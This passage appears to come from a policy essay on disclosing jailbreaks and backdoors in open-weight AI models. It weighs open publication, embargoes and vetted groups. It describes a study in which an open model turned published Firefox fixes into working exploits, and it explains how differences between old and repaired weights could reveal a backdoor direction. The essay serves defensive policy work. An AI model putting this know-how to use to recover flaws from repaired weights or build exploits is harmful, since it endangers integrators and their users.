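The ratio is also meaningless if nobody was attacking before publication, because it would divide by zero. Secrecy is most valuable in that case, but a researcher can rarely be sure that nobody is attacking. The model gives every attack equal weight, so a stolen refund counts as much as a stolen customer database. It assumes that attackers who fail against one integrator don't move on to a weaker one. It also leaves out what developers learn from published attacks when they train their next AI model, which may be the main long-run benefit of publishing.

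Nobody has good figures for *k* or *m*, and their values depend on what the researcher publishes. Naming the affected model and recommending tighter permissions may raise *m* a good deal without helping attackers much. Adding the text of the jailbreak mostly raises *k*, although integrators need it if they want to test their own copies.

### What happens after disclosure in software

The best argument for publishing is that it makes vendors release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a software vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average. At 2.5% a day, it would take 40.

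This result supports publishing as a way to get developers to release patches, but it is weak evidence of how many integrators would end up protected. Most software users can install a patch soon after it comes out, but an integrator may have to repeat its fine-tuning first. Pressure could also lead a developer to publish a bad repair, such as one that stops the jailbreak but makes the model refuse ordinary questions.

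A more recent experiment shows how a fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to the source code of its Firefox browser before it ships the new version to users. The time in between is called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could use the published changes to attack the version people were still running.

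KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that an open model received a Firefox version, some simple tools and the information public on that version's release date. It was told to look for fixes that hadn't shipped, then worked without further help. The model recognised Mozilla's security fixes even though Mozilla had described them as ordinary improvements. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read a file on the victim's computer.

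Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment, so a newcomer might not be able to repeat it for $1,000. Besides the published fixes, all the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a separate, unpublished vulnerability, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same total spending.

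Ament and colleagues' result weakens the old assumption that few people can turn a fix into an attack before users update, though they don't claim to know how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

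That advice doesn't work for open weights. Mozilla can hold back a source code change until it sends users the finished update. Larch's developer has to publish the repaired file for everyone to download, and from then on attackers can compare it with the old file while integrators are still deciding whether to update. The patch gap stays open for any integrator that never updates.

### Whether repaired weights give away the flaw

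Both of these studies concern software, where a fix may change a few lines that a person or a model can read. Retraining can change billions of weights slightly, and none of the changes is labelled with its purpose. The difference between the old and new files is easy to compute but much harder to understand.

Some repairs would be easier to interpret than others. Kim and colleagues' basic method for removing a backdoor subtracts `b(bᵀW)` from a layer's weights. Every column of that difference is a multiple of *b*, so anyone with the original and repaired weights could recover the direction *b*. This would show how the model's internal activity shifts when the backdoor activates, but not which words trigger it. Their full method adds further corrections, which would make the difference harder to interpret.

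An attacker might learn more by comparing how the two versions behave. If the old model answers a request that the new one refuses, the request may be related to the flaw. But retraining can also make a model refuse many harmless requests, as it did in the tests by Park and colleagues, so an attacker would have to sort through many false leads. A more precise repair is better for integrators but might reveal more about the flaw.

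It is an open question whether a model like GLM 5.3 could do with model weights what it did with Firefox. Someone should test this with a repaired open-weight model and a known jailbreak that the attacking model hasn't seen. The method could also help defenders, since an integrator could compare the weights before and after an unexplained update to find out what the developer had changed.

Until it is clear whether publishing attack methods helps defenders more than attackers, releasing repaired weights without an explanation is a poor compromise. Attackers who look for the flaw may find it, while integrators have no particular reason to install the new file unless the release includes a notice that the update matters for security.

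### Open publication, delay or a vetted group

The case for publishing to everyone at once is strongest when attackers already know the method. One of the jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been on social media since the previous model, so keeping it out of a security notice would have protected nobody. Public notices also reach integrators that nobody can identify, who include most users of a popular model.

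AI may be making secrecy less useful for other flaws too. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) told other open-source developers that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop using embargoes for such reports. He also worried that the companies running these models train them on users' prompts, which might help someone else find a bug that is still under embargo. He was asking for views and had no measurements, but his reasoning applies to jailbreaks that automated tools can find easily, and less to those that take an expert months to find.

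The case for delaying publication is that repairs take time. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no default deadline for publishing bugs the company finds in other people's software. OpenAI expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix. It reserves the right to publish, for example when doing so is in the public interest.

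An open-ended delay removes the pressure that made vendors act faster in the study by Arora and colleagues. It also does little for integrators of an open-weight model unless somebody warns them in the meantime. Larch's developer can use the time to retrain the model, but the furniture shop will be just as exposed throughout the embargo. Labs' non-disclosure agreements can make this worse by preventing the finder from warning anyone else. A fixed deadline, shortened if attacks begin, would keep most of the benefit of delay.

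A third option is to tell a selected group first. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months of Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai released an open-weight model with similar abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* suggests a similar limit on the length of such a head start.

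Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), published on 14 August. Epoch AI dates the model's wider release to the same month, so the partners probably had little time to prepare.

Other companies share fixes as well as access to models. Saini's *Security and Vendor response*, written for OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology, describes several such schemes. The security company Chainguard runs one called Athena, whose members submit unpublished vulnerabilities and receive patched software before the public does. Chainguard reported more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects when it launched Athena in June 2026. IBM and Red Hat sell subscriptions to Lightwell, which adapts fixes to the older versions that large companies still run. Lightwell's most exclusive tier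 was at first open only to financial firms.

Saini accepts that publishing a patch may now help attackers before it helps most defenders, but he objects that people who pay get protection first, although everyone depends on the same open-source software. IBM and Red Hat promise to send their fixes back to the original projects. Nobody can yet judge how well such promises work, because no vendor publishes how long members have a fix before the public does, or what share of the flaws it handles gets a public fix.

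A group for open-weight models could have the same problem. Suppose, as in the break-even calculation, that publication triples attacks. If an early warning protects 40% of integrators, and half of the rest protect themselves after publication, 70% end up protected and successful attacks fall by 10%. If the early warning protects only 10%, the protected share ends up at 55% and successful attacks rise by 35%.

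Even in the better case, the unprotected 30% face three times as many attacks as before. They are likely to be the smallest integrators, which have the fewest people to respond and are the least likely to be invited. The total can therefore fall while risk shifts from large companies to small ones.

Choosing members by how many users they can protect would reduce this problem. A hosting company can protect thousands of small customers who will never join a security group, while a bank that runs the model for its own staff protects only itself. The publisher of a popular quantised copy can replace it before the public announcement. The group also has to stay fairly small, because every extra member makes a leak more likely.

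Small integrators that run their own copies would still have to wait for the public notice, which should come on a fixed date and include mitigations that don't require new weights. The text of a serious jailbreak can usually be published later. The furniture shop, for example, can limit refunds without seeing it. Lohn and Hoffman, however, would put a working attack in the notice. An integrator that needs to test a fine-tuned copy could instead ask a hub or coordinator to run the attack and return only the success rate.
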